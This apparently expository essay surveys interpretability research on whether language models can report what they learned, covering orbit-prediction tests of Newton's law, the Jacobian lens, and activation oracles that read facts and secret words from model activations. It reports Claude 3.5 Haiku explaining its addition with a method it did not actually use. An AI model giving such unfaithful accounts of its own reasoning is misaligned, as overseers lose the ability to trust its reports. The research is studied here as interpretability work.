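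*Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* found that, without written reasoning, models failed to combine two facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents but succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training. A model might therefore be able to state two parts of a physical theory it learned from data, yet fail to draw a conclusion that needs both.

Models can sometimes describe both functions they have learned and their own trained behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make choices that followed one pattern, such as always taking the risky option. In some circumstances, the models then described themselves as risky. No training example stated this, but such a description is much less precise than a formula.

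An orbit version of these tests would be more informative with a force of 1/r^1.7 than with the familiar 1/r². If an experimenter fine-tuned a language model on distances and inverse-square forces under a made-up name, and it then wrote 1/r², that would prove little. As with the small constant in x + 5, the model might have learned only that the values fall with distance, and taken the exponent from textbooks. Between r = 1 and r = 2, a 1/r^1.7 force falls to 0.31 of its starting value, compared with 0.25 for 1/r², so the two are easy to tell apart in exact data. A model that wrote 1/r² for both would be reciting the textbook law.

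### Reasoning models with ten force values

Vafa and colleagues tested whether language models would apply Newton's law to orbit data without a hint that it was relevant. They used three reasoning models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, they prompted the models with 450 positions of a planet and told them it was orbiting a sun at the origin. Ten of the positions came with the size of the force, labeled only "outcome". The models could reason at any length before predicting the other outcomes.

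Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law. The fitted formulas were simpler than those for the orbit transformer, but Vafa and colleagues caution that they used far fewer solar systems, which may explain the difference.

The prompt never asked for a formula, so the experiment tested whether the models used the law, not whether they could state it. The sample prompt in the appendix contains very little information about the law. Its planet's distance from the sun falls from about 27 AU to about 25.6 AU. Over that range, an inverse-square force rises by about 11 per cent, and a straight line fits the force to within about 0.1 per cent. To arrive at Newton's law, a model would have had to guess from the setting that "outcome" meant force.

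On that orbit, though, a model could have predicted well without Newton's law by fitting a smooth curve through the ten labeled values. Poor predictions there would suggest a more basic problem than failing to think of the law, such as mistakes in writing out 450 numbers. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

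### The school method of addition

A model can also explain its answer with a correct method that it didn't use. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

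The description gives a correct method for addition, but not the one the network uses. It probably comes from the many explanations of arithmetic in the model's training text. Treutlein and colleagues graded definitions by whether they matched the true function, so their test would not catch a model that defined the function correctly but misdescribed how it computes it. A model that had learned to predict orbits by fitting ellipses might likewise explain its predictions with Newton's law.

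Researchers can test a model's description of its computation like any other hypothesis about its internals. If the network carried the 1 as described, some part of its activations should represent the carried digit, and erasing that representation should lower the answer from 95 to 85. If no part represents the digit, the description is wrong.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for information that the models are ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from an activation h at one layer. A small change to any number in h slightly changes the numbers in the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand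 texts, which gives one table J per layer, and then computed

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here W is the network's matrix for turning final activations into a score for each vocabulary token. The norm step rescales Jh, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts.

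Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, like a linear probe's prediction. But the weights come from the network's effect on its own output, so no one has to supply labels. The lens can therefore reveal a concept that the experimenter never thought to test, as long as a single token names it.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in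 the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Some effects of these swaps follow almost by definition. A lens direction makes the model more likely to say a certain word, so swapping "soccer" for "rugby" should change which sport the model names. Edits to output-entangled quantities have the same problem. The spider result is stronger evidence because the output was a number, not the name of an animal. The "spider" direction might have included a little of "eight", but swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the network first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

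Gurnee and colleagues also found a direction for each middle step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a part built from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they also stopped the change from spreading into the relevant lens directions. This is a reason to interpret probes cautiously, since most of a direction that identifies a concept may contribute little to how the network reasons with it.

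### What the model uses but doesn't report

A model can use information to guide its output without holding that information in a form it is ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in length. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46.

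They then edited the activations so that any count in the forties became one in the sixties. The model's stated answer changed to 65, but the line breaks didn't move. This pattern held across eleven passages. The network evidently used one form of the line length to break lines and could produce another to answer questions. This resembles tacit knowledge, except that the model could make the count explicit on request.

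The same thing happened with the language of a passage, although here the lens showed the language's name throughout. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. So a word can appear in the lens during a task that doesn't depend on it.

Reporting a value is also easier than reporting a method. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and separate interventions confirmed the order. A model could in principle report this sequence accurately. The lens doesn't show how the network adds 4 and 17, which is the kind of step Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed.

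The lens has two further limits when applied to a physical law, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both in general terms. It can name only concepts that have a single token, and it returns a list of words without the relations between them. If the list included "force", "distance" and "square", the network might be computing a force that decreases with the square of the distance or one that increases with it.

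Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step. It hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. A language model trained heavily on orbits might likewise learn to predict them as a routine skill, without encoding a law in a form it could report.

### A second model as interpreter

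To get laws out of a network that can't state them, Liu and colleagues suggested training a second network to interpret the first. The closest existing tool is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

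new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for length, so if h has length 10 and v has length 2, the software adds 5v. This keeps activations from different layers and models on the same scale.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations.

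To test whether oracles can find facts that aren't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle to identify details, such as the person's favorite food, from the model's activations. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

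Oracles are more useful when a model won't answer. For models trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it, the oracle found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. An oracle is also more relevant for an orbit transformer, which can't answer questions at all, but the published tests all involved language models.

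### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

The invented biographies make a good test because an oracle can't have learned them from its own training. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, is in every large language model's training text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text, which produces answers that look the same as if it had read the activation properly. Given activations from an orbit transformer, an oracle could recover the planet's positions, recognize an orbit, and answer "inverse-square law" even if the transformer had never learned that law.

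As a control, the experimenter could train one transformer on planets moving under an inverse-square force and another on planets moving under a force of 1/r^1.5, then feed both the same path and ask the oracle which law each network follows. Because the positions are identical, an oracle that relied on them and on physics it had already learned would give the same answer for both networks. If it instead gave the correct law for each, it would have to be using differences between the networks. The test would also need to include force laws that weren't in the oracle's training data, because otherwise the oracle could just learn to tell two kinds of network apart.

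Oracles also do not indicate when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that another group tested released oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. An answer such as "the planet is moving under gravity" would be true of every orbit and so give no information about the network.

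An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders*, from Anthropic, describes a way to check a model that interprets activations. The interpreter turns an activation into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the text must contain. This makes it harder for the interpreter to succeed with a plausible explanation unrelated to the activation.

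The check is less suited to finding laws, because a law is the same for every activation. A text that gave a planet's position and velocity might be enough to rebuild one activation from an orbit transformer. The second model could learn anything that never changes, including the effects of a force law, during training. The first model could then leave the law out of its text with little effect on the reconstruction. To find laws, an interpreter would probably have to compare activations from many orbits and explain how they change.
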